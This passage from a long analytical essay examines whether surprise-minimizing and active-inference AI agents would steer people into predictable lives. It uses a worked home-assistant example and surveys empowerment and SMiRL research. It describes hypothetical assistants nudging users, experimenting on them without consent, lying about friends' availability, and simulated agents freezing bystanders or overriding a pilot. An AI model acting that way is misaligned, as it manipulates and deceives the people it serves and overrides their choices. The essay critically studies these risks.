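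*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that also learn how their actions change the world. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the priors as entropy terms added to plain inference, and says that active inference differs from other types of inference only in the choice of those terms.

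This work answers part of the criticism, since it shows that one kind of calculation can cover perception, planning and curiosity. But the epistemic priors, unlike ordinary beliefs about the world, depend on the agent's own current inferences, and the researchers chose them so that the calculation would produce G. Millidge and colleagues therefore seem right on the most relevant point, that minimizing surprise doesn't by itself make an agent curious. Someone who wants to know whether an agent will value human variety has to check whether its designers included an epistemic term and which sign they gave it. SMiRL agents, for example, have no epistemic term.

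### When there is nothing left to learn

Even an agent with the right epistemic term can run out of things to learn. The assistant from earlier, which keeps a count of each activity starting from one, assumes that the person chooses each activity with a fixed but unknown probability. On the first evening, its prediction has an entropy of 2 bits, and it expects that 1.56 bits would remain on average if it knew the true probabilities. The difference, 0.44 bits, is how much it expects to learn about them that evening. If the person then does each activity seven times over four weeks, the assistant expects to learn 0.07 bits the next evening. After a year of evenly divided evenings, it expects to learn only about 0.006 bits. The person's activities still vary as much as before, but the assistant now treats nearly all of that variation as noise.

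Schwartenbeck and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulation. Their agent had 32 chances to choose between a small, certain reward and a gamble on a larger one, and it didn't know the odds of the gamble. When the true chance of winning was 50%, it mostly gambled for the first ten trials to learn the odds. Once it was confident of them, it switched to the safe option, partly because it preferred unambiguous states. When the true chance was 75%, it mostly kept gambling because the gamble paid better.

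*Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) describes a method designed to make an agent give less weight to information as it approaches the certainty it needs. This saves effort in a scientific search, for example, but it would also remove an assistant's reason to leave a well-understood person alone.

Defenders can reply that people change. If the hidden mood is new every evening, each free choice provides 2 bits of information for as long as the arrangement lasts. Tastes change too, so old knowledge goes out of date. Friston and colleagues also include information gain about the structure of the model itself. An assistant that isn't sure whether the person's choices are random therefore has a reason to keep watching for a pattern. This is probably also the best answer to the problem of noise, although an agent that found no pattern would eventually stop looking.

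A harder problem is that the agent may get its information another way. Suppose the assistant asks at six o'clock what the person is in the mood for, and the person answers truthfully. Watching what they do that evening then adds no information. If nudges work whatever the mood, leaving the person alone has an average G of 2.07 bits and nudging them towards the film has a G of 1.35 bits, just as when choices were noise. The assistant can now predict the evening either way, so it nudges because of its mild preference for films. Curiosity had counteracted that preference only because the assistant had to watch the person's choice to find out their mood.

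### Learning by provoking people

An agent can also learn about people by doing things to them. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) shows that removing the agent's preferences turns expected free energy into the standard criterion for designing experiments, which is to choose the experiment expected to give the most information. Da Costa and colleagues describe the motive as wanting to answer "what would happen if I did that?" When "that" is something done to a person, it amounts to an experiment on someone who may not have agreed to it.

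Seeking information could even lead the assistant to start steering. Suppose it regards the person's four choices as noise but doesn't know whether nudges work on them. It thinks a nudge is equally likely to raise the chance of a film to 97% or to do nothing. It would learn nothing about this by leaving the person alone, but would gain an average of 0.46 bits of information from a single nudge. If the person watches the film, the assistant's confidence that nudges work rises from 50% to about 80%, and if they do something else, it falls to about 4%. The assistant would have this reason to try the nudge even if it didn't care about films.

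*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) applies active inference to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Players sometimes make moves they didn't intend, so the agent has to tell accidental moves from intended ones. It acts to learn how the other player responds, instead of just waiting for experience to accumulate. A quick way to find out whether someone retaliates is to defect against them. Similarly, a home assistant might hold back a message from a person's friend to see how the person reacts.

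Preferences limit which experiments are worth doing. Suppose the assistant's preferences give a probability of one in a thousand to the person being upset, which makes the surprise of that outcome about 10 bits. An experiment with a 10% chance of upsetting them then adds about 1 bit of expected surprise, more than the 0.46 bits of information that the assistant would gain from the nudge. The assistant would do better to ask a question or suggest a new recipe. This protection comes from the preference against upsetting people, and it covers only harms that the designers thought to include.

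Designers can also change how much weight the agent gives to information, but this involves a trade-off. According to *Pragmatic Curiosity*, an agent that gives information a very large weight seeks it even when it has little practical use. In the evenings example where choices reveal a mood, the assistant leaves the person alone only if the epistemic value has a weight of at least 0.41. With a weight a little above 2, the experiment that might upset the person becomes worth doing.

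## The reply that everything depends on what the agent prefers

A preference against upsetting people can stop an assistant from running some experiments on them, and a preference for people to live varied lives might stop it from simplifying those lives. Defenders of active inference first worked out this reply for animals, to answer the dark-room problem.

In the 2012 dialogue between Thornton, Friston and Clark, Friston develops the usual reply that surprise is relative to a model. Sensations in a dark room hardly vary, so their entropy is low. But an animal that expects a rich, changing world still finds the room surprising and leaves.

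Thornton objects that minimizing surprise doesn't determine how an agent will behave. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimize surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another does nothing. A third wanders off and ends up looking at a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that one robot would have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a robot designer would select it. That criterion may be fine for camera robots, but a designer who used it to choose among home assistants might well pick the one whose household had become the most regular.

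### Preferences that explain too much

Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), develop the objection into a dilemma. The claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them is either false, since people may not predict this, or trivially true, because a theorist can explain any behavior this way. The theorist could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement", used this way, explained nothing.

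Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answer that creatures make optimistic predictions and act to make them true. An animal keeps expecting adequate blood sugar during a famine, and this drives it to look for food. They say the theory is testable because once someone specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything it does must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

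In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone point out that what counts as optimistic depends on what a creature wants, so appealing to optimism reintroduces desires. Two of their examples are about human psychology but apply even better to machines.

The "Homeostatic Room" is a dark room with a drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. It should satisfy a creature whose only expectations are about its body, but people would probably still leave. A care robot whose only preferences were about its residents' temperature, hydration and safety would have no objection to keeping them in one.

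Preferences also matter when predictions are pessimistic. Suppose someone expects to drink too much on a night out, so they ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions worked as goals, this one would make the person drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, might encourage them. A surprise-minimizing assistant in the friends' place could also encourage the drinking. An assistant whose preferences are separate from its predictions avoids this, because it can predict heavy drinking and still prefer that it not happen. SMiRL agents have no such separate preferences.

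### A specification that people can read

Much of this dispute disappears when the agent is a machine. Sun and Firestone object that a psychologist can invent the expectations after seeing the behavior, but an engineer has to write them down before the agent acts. Other people can then read them and work out what the agent should do. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on identifying agency in AI systems, adds that such an agent always chooses by minimizing expected free energy, so any unexpected action must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a wrong model of the world.

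But if suitable preferences can produce almost any behavior, we can't tell much about whether an agent is safe from knowing that it minimizes surprise. Its safety depends almost entirely on how its preferences are specified, and preferences about people are hard to specify. Murray-Smith and colleagues expect that eliciting and calibrating preferences about human behavior will take researchers a lot of work. They also discuss agents that learn their preferences. Learned preferences are probably harder to inspect, and they can change after someone has inspected them.

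Suppose the home assistant starts with equal preferences for the four activities and updates them with the same counts it used earlier for its predictions. After thirty evenings of films, its preferences give films a probability of 31/34, or 91%. A film now has 0.13 bits of surprise and a walk has 5.1 bits, so the assistant now strongly prefers films. If the counts had started at 1,000 each instead of one, the same thirty evenings would have raised the probability of films only from 25% to 25.6%.

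Van de Cruys and colleagues describe human goals in similar terms, as expectations that resist evidence to different degrees. Their example is a girl who sees herself as a math whiz and revises that belief when she finds that she isn't that good at math. Designers would presumably want a preference that protects people to be much harder to revise. But the assistant would then also be slow to learn that someone really does like routine.

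### Testing a preference for variety

Suppose the designers give each activity a fixed preferred probability of 0.25. Every activity then has a surprise of 2 bits, so the expected surprise is 2 bits whether the assistant leaves the person alone or nudges them into the film routine. An assistant scored only on expected surprise would be indifferent between the two.

Risk gives a different answer because it compares whole distributions. The free evenings match the preferred proportions exactly, so their risk is zero, while the routine's risk is 1.76 bits. Trying to match a distribution therefore gives an agent a reason to favor variety that it wouldn't have if it were maximizing an ordinary score for each outcome. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* uses this to suggest why people like variety more when buying chocolate bars than when buying cars. The differences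 between chocolate bars matter less, so variety has more influence on the choice.

The effect is fairly robust in this example. If the designers favored films and gave the other three activities equal probabilities, the routine would have the lower risk only once the preferred probability of films exceeded about 64%.

But expected free energy also includes ambiguity, which depends on whether the assistant's model treats the person's choices as signs of a hidden mood or as noise. With equal preferences, the figures in bits are:

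| Assistant's model | Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices reveal a mood | Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choices reveal a mood | Routine | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Choices are noise | Leave alone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Choices are noise | Routine | 1.76 | 0.24 | 2 |

The preference for variety works if choices reveal a mood. If they are noise, the two plans tie, and even a slight preference for films would make the assistant choose the routine. In that case, no preferences about single evenings can make free evenings beat every possible routine. G is then just the expected surprise under the preferences, and the assistant minimizes it by always bringing about the activity with the highest preferred probability.

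Preferences about longer periods can lead the assistant to leave the person alone. Suppose it prefers only that a week include at least three different activities, and it gives such weeks a preferred probability of 95%. A varied week then has 0.07 bits of surprise and any other week has 4.32 bits. Free evenings produce a varied week about 95% of the time, and the routine does so about 1% of the time. The expected surprise is 0.27 bits a week with free evenings and 4.27 bits with the routine, so the assistant leaves the evenings free even if it regards the person's choices as noise.

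### Variety without choice

But the assistant could do better by drawing up a timetable, with a film on Monday, a book on Tuesday, a walk on Wednesday and so on. If the person follows it, every week is varied and the expected surprise falls to 0.07 bits. The assistant would then prefer the timetable to free choice, and it could predict every evening perfectly.

Asking for unpredictable evenings wouldn't help either, because the assistant could draw lots each evening for someone who always follows its recommendations. With equal preferences for the activities, the risk would still be zero. If the assistant's model included the result of the draw as a hidden state, the ambiguity would also be zero, because the result would determine the activity. G would then be 0, compared with 2 bits for free evenings that the assistant modeled as noise, so the assistant would draw lots rather than let the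 person decide.

The person's choice is missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. A monk who prays at the same hours every day may have much autonomy in this sense, although his days have very low entropy. Someone whose assistant draws lots to decide what they do each day has little autonomy, even though their days are varied.

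### Preferring that people keep their options

Some researchers have tried training assistants to increase human empowerment, a measure of the person's influence over what happens. The earlier discussion of empowerment concerned the agent's own influence, as a reason for it to make people compliant. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) calculates human empowerment using whichever mix of the person's actions gives the highest value.

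Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a variant called effective empowerment. They work it out from what the person actually does, whereas the original depends on what the person could do. The two measures give these results for the evenings, in bits:

| Evenings | Variety | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
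| Free and varied | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Assistant draws lots | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Film routine after nudging | 0.24 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Film routine the person chose unprompted | 0.24 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Only films available | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drawing lots scores badly on both measures, because the person's actions no longer make any difference. Persuading someone to watch films every night doesn't lower an assistant's score on the original measure, since the person could still go for a walk. It does lower the score on effective empowerment, but the score would fall just as much if the person had settled on films unprompted, so the assistant might disturb a routine that the person liked. Neither measure distinguishes the routine the assistant encouraged from the one the person chose unprompted, because the two differ only in how the person came to want films.

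The original measure also doesn't account for false beliefs. If the home assistant lied that the person's friends were busy, the person could still visit them, so the measure would stay at 2 bits. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, judges disempowerment partly by how inaccurate people's beliefs about reality are.

An assistant that knew what the person wanted could tell a welcome routine from an unwelcome one. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) describes alignment as inferring another's preferences and acting in line with them. It says that no one has yet developed agents that can represent others with different models of the world.

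Du and colleagues found in a simulation that inferring a person's goal wrongly can be worse than not inferring it. An assistant could move heavy blocks that surrounded a simulated person. When the assistant considered two possible goals and one was correct, the person always reached it. When neither was correct, the person succeeded only 55% of the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal. An assistant that maximized empowerment always succeeded without guessing the goal, although the person needed 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.57.

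Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. Adding an empowerment bonus to the copilot's training raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

True empowerment was too slow to compute, so the bonus measured how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied over ten random runs. This worked in the game, but in a setting with a lot of randomness, an assistant could earn such a bonus without giving the person any more control.

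Myers and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect empowerment to help, proving that over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on how well a person achieves their goals on average. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the situations they might reach, but people's goals are rarely like that. They point out that an assistant shouldn't try to stop a couple from having a child just because the couple would then have fewer choices of vacation. Myers and colleagues tested their method only with simulated people. They also warn that surprise minimization and similar built-in motives may lead to antisocial behavior around humans.

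In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant to use predictability without imposing it. They start with programs that people have already written. From a random point in a program, they use a language model to measure the surprise of the text that follows, and keep the longest stretch whose total surprise stays below a threshold. With a threshold of 2 bits, for example, they would keep the longest stretch to which the model gives a probability above 0.25. They train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop, so that it does the routine parts and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

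In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the accepted characters. The assistant had no incentive to make people more predictable because its training text already existed, as it does for a language model in basic training.

### Whose options count

Helping one person can take options away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small simulated grids where an assistant helped a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. They generated 400 layouts and trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. This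 happened in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

Some assistants blocked the bystander's way with boxes. Others left a trapped bystander in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. The two objectives differed most when the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. In that setting, assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for assistants that maximized the user's empowerment.

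Yang and colleagues suggest that the first kind treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The second kind calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. This explanation is a conjecture about simple simulated agents, but the behavior resembles the worry about surprise-minimizing agents, because an assistant with a well-meant preference about one person made someone else hold still.

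In a further test, they trained the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less.

A plain sum can also hide inequality. If two people can each reach four outcomes reliably, they have 2 bits each and 4 bits in total. If one can reach sixteen and the other only one, the total is still 4 bits. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a long-term measure of human power that penalizes inequality and risk. They suggest that agents should maximize it only "softly", and they cautiously judge that this might be safer than giving agents direct goals.

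*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds a similar measure from each person's ability to achieve a range of possible goals, which may change over time. It combines these abilities across goals, people and future moments. An agent using this measure doesn't have to guess which goal someone has now, but its designers have to give it a model of how people would act under each goal. If nobody in that model ever wanted to go dancing, the agent could remove every chance to dance without lowering its score.

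## The view that making each other predictable is ordinary and useful

Living things constantly make their surroundings more predictable, and people make one another more predictable, often to everyone's benefit. Someone who promises to be home at six gives up a little freedom, and the rest of the household knows when to start cooking. Research in biology and psychology gives some reasons to doubt the assumption behind the worry about surprise-minimizing agents, which is that people lose something when an agent makes them easier to predict.

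### Worn paths

Biologists call it niche construction when organisms alter their surroundings in ways that help them survive. Earthworms change the structure and chemistry of the soil, so later generations grow up in different soil from their ancestors. People in a hurry cut across the corner of a park and leave a faint track, which attracts others who keep it open. Planners call this a desire path. Murray-Smith and colleagues consider it similar when people sort the documents on their computer desktops into clusters.

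In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Bruineberg and colleagues simulate how a desire path forms. An active inference agent starts in one corner of an 8 × 8 grid and tries to reach another corner without stepping on closed squares. It can see only whether its current square is open or closed. It plans one move ahead and gets 16 moves per trial. It counts how often it has found each square open or closed, much as the home assistant counts activities, and learns faster if its counts start low.

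The grid changes by the same rule. Each visit adds one to a square's "open" count, and the square's chance of appearing open is its open count divided by its total count. For example, a square with counts of 1 open and 9 closed appears open 10% of the time, and nine visits raise this to 53%. If the counts had started at 10 and 90, nine visits would raise it only to 17%.

Bruineberg and colleagues combined fast and slow learners with grids that changed easily or hardly at all. By the fourth trial, the agents were behaving as follows:

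| | Grid hardly changes | Grid changes easily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent learns fast | Finds the existing open path and keeps to it | Keeps to the existing path and never tries the shortcut it has opened |
| Agent learns slowly | Finds no open path | Wears a new path towards its goal |

Over 32 trials, the fast learner in the grid that hardly changed had the lowest free energy. The fast learner in the changeable grid always expected to be mildly surprised, because it kept changing what it was trying to predict. The slow learner in the changeable grid improved gradually as its path formed. So changing the world isn't always a better way to lower surprise than learning about it, and in this small example learning worked best.

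None of these agents was trying to simplify anything. Bruineberg and colleagues deliberately gave them no knowledge of their effect on the grid, and point out that an agent with that knowledge could plan a convenient route and then establish it by travelling it repeatedly.

Grass also has no preferences about where a path goes. When an agent's surroundings include other agents, they all adapt to one another. *A variational approach to niche construction* gives the example of two simulated songbirds that hear each other and synchronize. Bruineberg and colleagues expect that a stubborn agent would force more flexible ones to adapt to it, though they didn't simulate this. Two agents could then become equally predictable to each other even if one did nearly all the adapting.

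### Doing what others expect

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, argue that people conform partly because it keeps other people predictable. They imagine two people, Amelia and Bob, who each predict what the other will do. If Amelia does something unexpected, Bob learns from it, and what he learns may change how he behaves. Amelia usually can't tell how he will change, so her own predictions about him get worse. In simplified form:

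Amelia's prediction error about Bob ∝ the gap between what Amelia does and what Bob expects her to do

Processing prediction errors takes energy, and the human brain already uses about 20% of the body's energy. So Amelia benefits from doing what Bob expects, even if he would never punish or reward her. Theriault and colleagues suggest that people feel this as an obligation, such as the obligation to stifle a cough in a quiet hallway.

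Amelia can also make herself more predictable to Bob by changing what he expects. If she says "I'll use this pen" before reaching across his desk, she can do what she wanted without startling him. This makes a person easier to predict without making their life more uniform, as does telling the home assistant one's plans for the evening.

The evidence for the theory is indirect. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, an investor could give money to a trustee. The money then grew to several times its value, and the trustee could return any amount. Trustees generally returned what they thought the investor expected, although they could have kept everything without reprisal. Chang and colleagues attributed this to a wish to avoid guilt. Theriault and colleagues show that their own formula is equivalent to the one for guilt, so the result fits both explanations. They also say that nobody knows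 the exact relation between prediction error and energy use.

They acknowledge that conforming has drawbacks. Someone who always conforms may let others take advantage of them, and is easy to manipulate. The motive to conform can also keep an unjust social order in place, because people have more to lose by disturbing an order that is predictable. For example, a woman who hears a sexist comment may let it pass because she can't tell whether objecting would bring support or backlash.

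### Mindshaping

In *What Is Mindshaping?*, the philosopher Zawidzki (2026) argues that people shape one another's minds to be more alike, and therefore easier to interpret. They do this from birth through imitation, teaching, norms and the stories they tell about themselves. A common explanation of why humans cooperate so well is that they are good at working out what others think. Zawidzki doubts that this is enough, because any behavior is compatible with countless combinations of beliefs and desires. For example, the same thing may frighten one person and leave another indifferent, depending on what each knows about it.

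Suppose ten yes-or-no beliefs could affect how a stranger reacts to something. That gives 1,024 possible combinations. If a shared upbringing has settled eight of the beliefs the same way for everyone, only four combinations remain.

The term "mindshaping" comes from Mameli, who used it in 2001 to describe how attributing a mental state to someone can help bring that state about. According to Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, Mameli was also interested in how mindreading and mindshaping affect each other, whereas Zawidzki expects mindshaping to replace mindreading as the foundation of human social life.

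Zawidzki describes the main challenge to this idea as bootstrapping, or how people could learn to meet each other's expectations without first being able to read minds. Theriault and colleagues offer a partial solution. For example, Amelia can make a rough guess about what Bob expects, act on it, and watch whether he becomes harder to predict. If he does, her guess was probably wrong. They think that the ability to read minds and the ability to meet expectations improve each other.

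If Zawidzki is right, nobody grows up free of outside influence, so we can't judge an assistant by whether it leaves people as they would have been without any. But the fact that people have always shaped each other doesn't make all such shaping good. *Mindshaping*, Huebner's review of Zawidzki's 2013 book, recounts Mameli's example of adults with fixed ideas about girls' emotions. They keep girls away from "boyish" toys and activities, and the girls' different experiences then lead them to behave as the adults expected. Huebner thinks Zawidzki's core hypothesis is probably true, but wishes the book had engaged with philosophers such as Foucault, who wrote about surveillance and social policing.

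### Stereotypes that come true

*Stereotypes and self-fulfilling prophecies in the Bayesian brain* (2023) argues that stereotypes can be accurate partly because people act on them. On this account, a stereotype is a prediction about a group that someone has learned from experience. It should be roughly right if the group members the person has encountered are typical. Often they aren't. For example, the paper suggests that Hollywood films probably helped create the false belief that blonde women are unintelligent.

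Suppose a teacher decides, without good reason, that a student is weak. The teacher notices the student's mistakes more than the successes. The student picks up the teacher's opinion from comments, grades and body language, comes to believe it, and gives up sooner on hard problems. The poor results then confirm what the teacher expected, and both become more confident that the student is weak.

A review of 464 studies of how one person's expectations affect another found an average effect of 0.63 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 74th percentile. In a later experiment, the effect was 0.65 standard deviations when one person held the expectation and 1.69 when two did. If the effect also grew this way with software, an assistant that gave many teachers or employers the same expectation of someone could affect that person far more than one prejudiced individual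 would.

The social psychologist Jussim agrees that stereotypes are often accurate but argues that self-fulfilling effects are small and may fade over time. The experiments don't settle this, because they measure what an expectation can do, not how often people hold false ones in ordinary life. In a comparison of 34 countries, a stronger unconscious association of science with men went with a larger gap between boys and girls in science and mathematics, but either could have caused the other.

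Even a modest effect would mean that a prediction's accuracy doesn't prove it harmless. Suppose a student would have a 60% chance of passing an exam if left alone, but the teacher predicts 30%. The teacher's average surprise is 1.25 bits. Correcting the prediction to 60% would lower it to 0.97 bits. If the teacher's low expectations instead reduced the student's real chance to 30%, it would fall to 0.88 bits. The teacher would then be less surprised on average than if they had corrected the prediction, and checking only their accuracy would not reveal the harm to the student.

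### A person and a computer adapting to each other

Murray-Smith and colleagues apply the idea of mutual adaptation to computers. They describe interaction as a negotiation in which the person and the computer each act to control what they perceive. The person presses keys until the screen shows what they want. The computer changes its display, makes a sound or vibrates, and observes how the person responds. A sophisticated computer could model the person, including the person's model of the computer.

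Murray-Smith and colleagues expect such a pair to settle into "a mutually predictable region" of behavior. They see this as an advantage because the computer then doesn't need an accurate model of unusual behavior. But someone worried about simplification would want to protect unusual behavior. The paper presents a theory without any implementation or results, so it has no evidence on how much unusual behavior would survive.

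Where the pair settles depends on who adapts faster. Suppose a person likes to have dinner at eight, and an assistant that controls the oven and sends reminders expects it at six. If each moves 5% of the way towards the other every day, they settle at seven. If the person moves 10% and the assistant 1%, they settle at about 6:11. In both cases each ends up predicting the other almost perfectly, so their accuracy doesn't show that the person did most of the adapting in the second case.

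Murray-Smith and colleagues would measure freedom by how many different goals the person and computer can reach together and how many ways the person has of reaching them. They acknowledge that relieving someone of a task also reduces their freedom in that task.

### Telling a useful convention from a harmful one

Traffic rules, a carer's daily routine for a patient, and an assistant that narrows its user's habits all make people more predictable. Few people object to traffic rules, but most would object to the assistant if they knew what it was doing. Four tests might explain the difference: whether people consented to the regularity, whether it can be reversed, whether each side has equal influence over the other, and whose purposes it serves.

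Consent alone doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to make someone more predictable. Hardly any drivers were asked which side of the road they wanted to use. Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019), in *Regimes of Expectations*, treat a red traffic light as a cue that stores a community's shared expectations, so that drivers don't have to work out what everyone else expects. Some people obey it at four in the morning with nobody around, though they probably never explicitly agreed to. A patient with advanced dementia may be unable to consent to a routine that helps them. The assistant's user may sincerely approve of watching a film every night because the assistant has changed what they enjoy. Their approval would mean much more if the assistant had explained what it was going to do and asked beforehand, but few people would agree to have their interests narrowed so that software could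 predict them better.

A regularity is also less worrying if people can get out of it. One driver can't change which side of the road people drive on, but a country can, and the rule leaves drivers free to choose where they go. A carer can drop a routine at any time, but a patient who has had every meal in bed for months may have lost the strength to walk to the table. The assistant's user can likewise ignore its suggestions, but friends who have had no reply from the user for a year may have stopped sending invitations. Whether the change is reversible therefore depends on what the person lost while using the assistant, as well as on whether they can switch it off.

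Drivers have roughly equal influence on each other, since each accepts the same limits and benefits when others do too. A carer has much more power than a patient, but a good carer adapts a lot, for example by serving breakfast later after a bad night. So unequal power doesn't by itself make a routine harmful. The assistant is more worrying if it behaves like the one that moved dinner to 6:11, barely adjusting while its user keeps adjusting to it. Developers could check for this by recording how much the user's and the assistant's behavior have each changed since the start.

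The purpose of making things predictable seems to matter most. Suppose two care homes both serve breakfast at eight, one because the residents become anxious when they don't know what is coming next, and the other because it suits the staff rota. Their timetables are equally predictable, but if the residents began sleeping until ten, only the first home's purpose would give it a reason to move breakfast. Similarly, if a user says they would like to see friends more often, an assistant that serves the user will help them do it, even though their evenings become harder to predict. An assistant scored only on avoiding surprise has no such reason to help.

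Surprise-minimizing agents differ most from people who follow conventions in why they seek predictability. Drivers want predictable traffic because they want to arrive safely, and they would give up a rule that caused more accidents than it prevented. A surprise-minimizing agent seeks predictability as a means to something else only if its designers have given it other goals.

An agent can also make people more predictable without choosing what they do. Theriault and colleagues distinguish "directing influence", which gets others to do something specific, from "stabilizing influence", which means meeting their expectations so that they have less reason to change. A home assistant has stabilizing influence when it always responds the same way to the same request, and directing influence when it plays trailers to get its user to watch a film. In *Trust as Extended Control*, Schoeller, Miller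 and colleagues (2021) similarly tie trust in a machine to a person's confidence about how it will respond to their actions. They suggest that machines could use signs of boredom and surprise to detect when someone relies on them too much or too little. An assistant could use the same signs to detect that its user has tired of a routine, but it would need a reason to act on them even when the bored user is easier to predict.

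## Experiments: do the agents hide, watch or take control?

Researchers have trained surprise-minimizing agents since 2019, mostly in video games and small simulated worlds. Some agents hid from whatever was hard to predict, some watched it, and some stopped it from moving. Their behavior depended largely on details of the reward.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an agent that minimizes expected free energy acts on real or simulated people while researchers measure how varied the people's behavior stays. Such an experiment would tell us the most about people. Most of the evidence instead comes from experiments with blocks, dots, monsters and butterflies.

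### Rewarding familiarity alone

A SMiRL agent's reward is the log-probability of its current state under a model fitted to the episode so far. Berseth and colleagues trained one on a small Tetris board, 4 squares wide and 10 high. The model records how often each square has been full, and the surprise of a board is the sum of the surprises of its 40 squares.

If each square of a 40-square board has been full 10% of the time, an empty square has 0.15 bits of surprise and a full one has 3.32. An empty board then has about 6 bits, and each full square adds about 3.2. If each square had been full half the time, any board would have 40 bits. The agent can therefore keep surprise low by keeping the board nearly empty throughout the game, which in Tetris means clearing rows. After training, it played almost perfectly, although it was never rewarded for its score. Agents rewarded for novelty made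 increasingly unusual heaps of blocks, and their scores fell.

Losing quickly also kept surprise low. In Tetris, an agent could pile the pieces into one tower and end the game before the board had changed much, so Berseth and colleagues made episodes continue after a loss. In the shooting game Doom, agents learned to end the game as soon as possible because this returned them to a familiar starting position. They learned to dodge fireballs only after the researchers made the player invulnerable during training. In both games, the useful behavior depended partly on people preventing the agents from keeping surprise low by losing.

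In a third game, a haunted house, enemies chase the agent, and a safe room lies behind doors that move between episodes. Searching for the doors increases surprise at first, but reaching the safe room lowers it for the rest of the episode. The SMiRL agent didn't explore enough to find the room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting places it had rarely been. This supports the earlier doubt about whether interfering is worth the added surprise, since an agent may never discover a plan that raises surprise before lowering it.

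Berseth and colleagues also compared the entropy of the states each agent visited with the entropy of the states a random policy visited. A negative difference means that the agent made its world more predictable than random play did. The novelty-seeking agent uses random network distillation (RND), which rewards it for reaching states that a neural network hasn't yet learned to predict.

| Game | SMiRL minus random | Novelty-seeker minus random |
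| --- | --- | --- |
| Doom, *Defend the Line* | −43.1 | −0.3 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | +1.5 |
| Doom, *Take Cover* | −7.3 | −1.2 |
| Assault | −56.9 | +11.3 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | +17.2 |
| River Raid | +5.8 | −5.5 |

The size of the gap isn't comparable between games, because the states and models differ, but its sign and the contrasts within each row are informative. In Tetris and Doom, things become disordered unless somebody acts, so a surprise-minimizing agent has a lot to do. In Berzerk it has little to gain over random play, and in River Raid it ended up with more entropy than random play, even though it was rewarded for reducing it. A home with a person in it is probably more like Tetris in this respect, since plenty happens there without the agent.

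Designers can also choose what is familiar to an agent. When Berseth and colleagues started a Tetris agent's model off with pictures of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble one.

### Two rooms

In most of these games, the agent could see nearly everything that mattered. In 2021, Rhinehart and colleagues studied agents that couldn't. Their simplest world has an empty room on the left and a room with moving dots on the right. The agent sees only a small square around itself. It can move, wait or "tag" a dot within view, which stops that dot for the rest of the episode. The larger version of this world has 15 × 15 cells and five dots. The agent sees 5 × 5 cells at a time, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

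The agent learns a model that turns its camera images into beliefs about the hidden state of the world, including the dots it can't currently see. Rhinehart and colleagues used these beliefs to define several rewards:

- **Certainty:** minus the entropy of the agent's current belief.
- **Information gain:** the divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and what it had predicted beforehand.
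- **Niche creation:** the expected log-probability of the current state under the average of all the agent's beliefs so far in the episode. This is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs.
- **IC2**, their main proposal: niche creation plus the entropy of the current belief. This equals minus the divergence between the current belief and the episode's average.
- **Niche creation plus information gain.**

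The household robot and the dog that wanders among four rooms show how these differ. The robot can ignore the dog, follow it with the camera or shut it in the kitchen. These are the long-run average rewards in bits per hour, where higher is better:

| Reward | Ignore | Follow | Shut in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMiRL on camera images | 0 | −2 | 0 |
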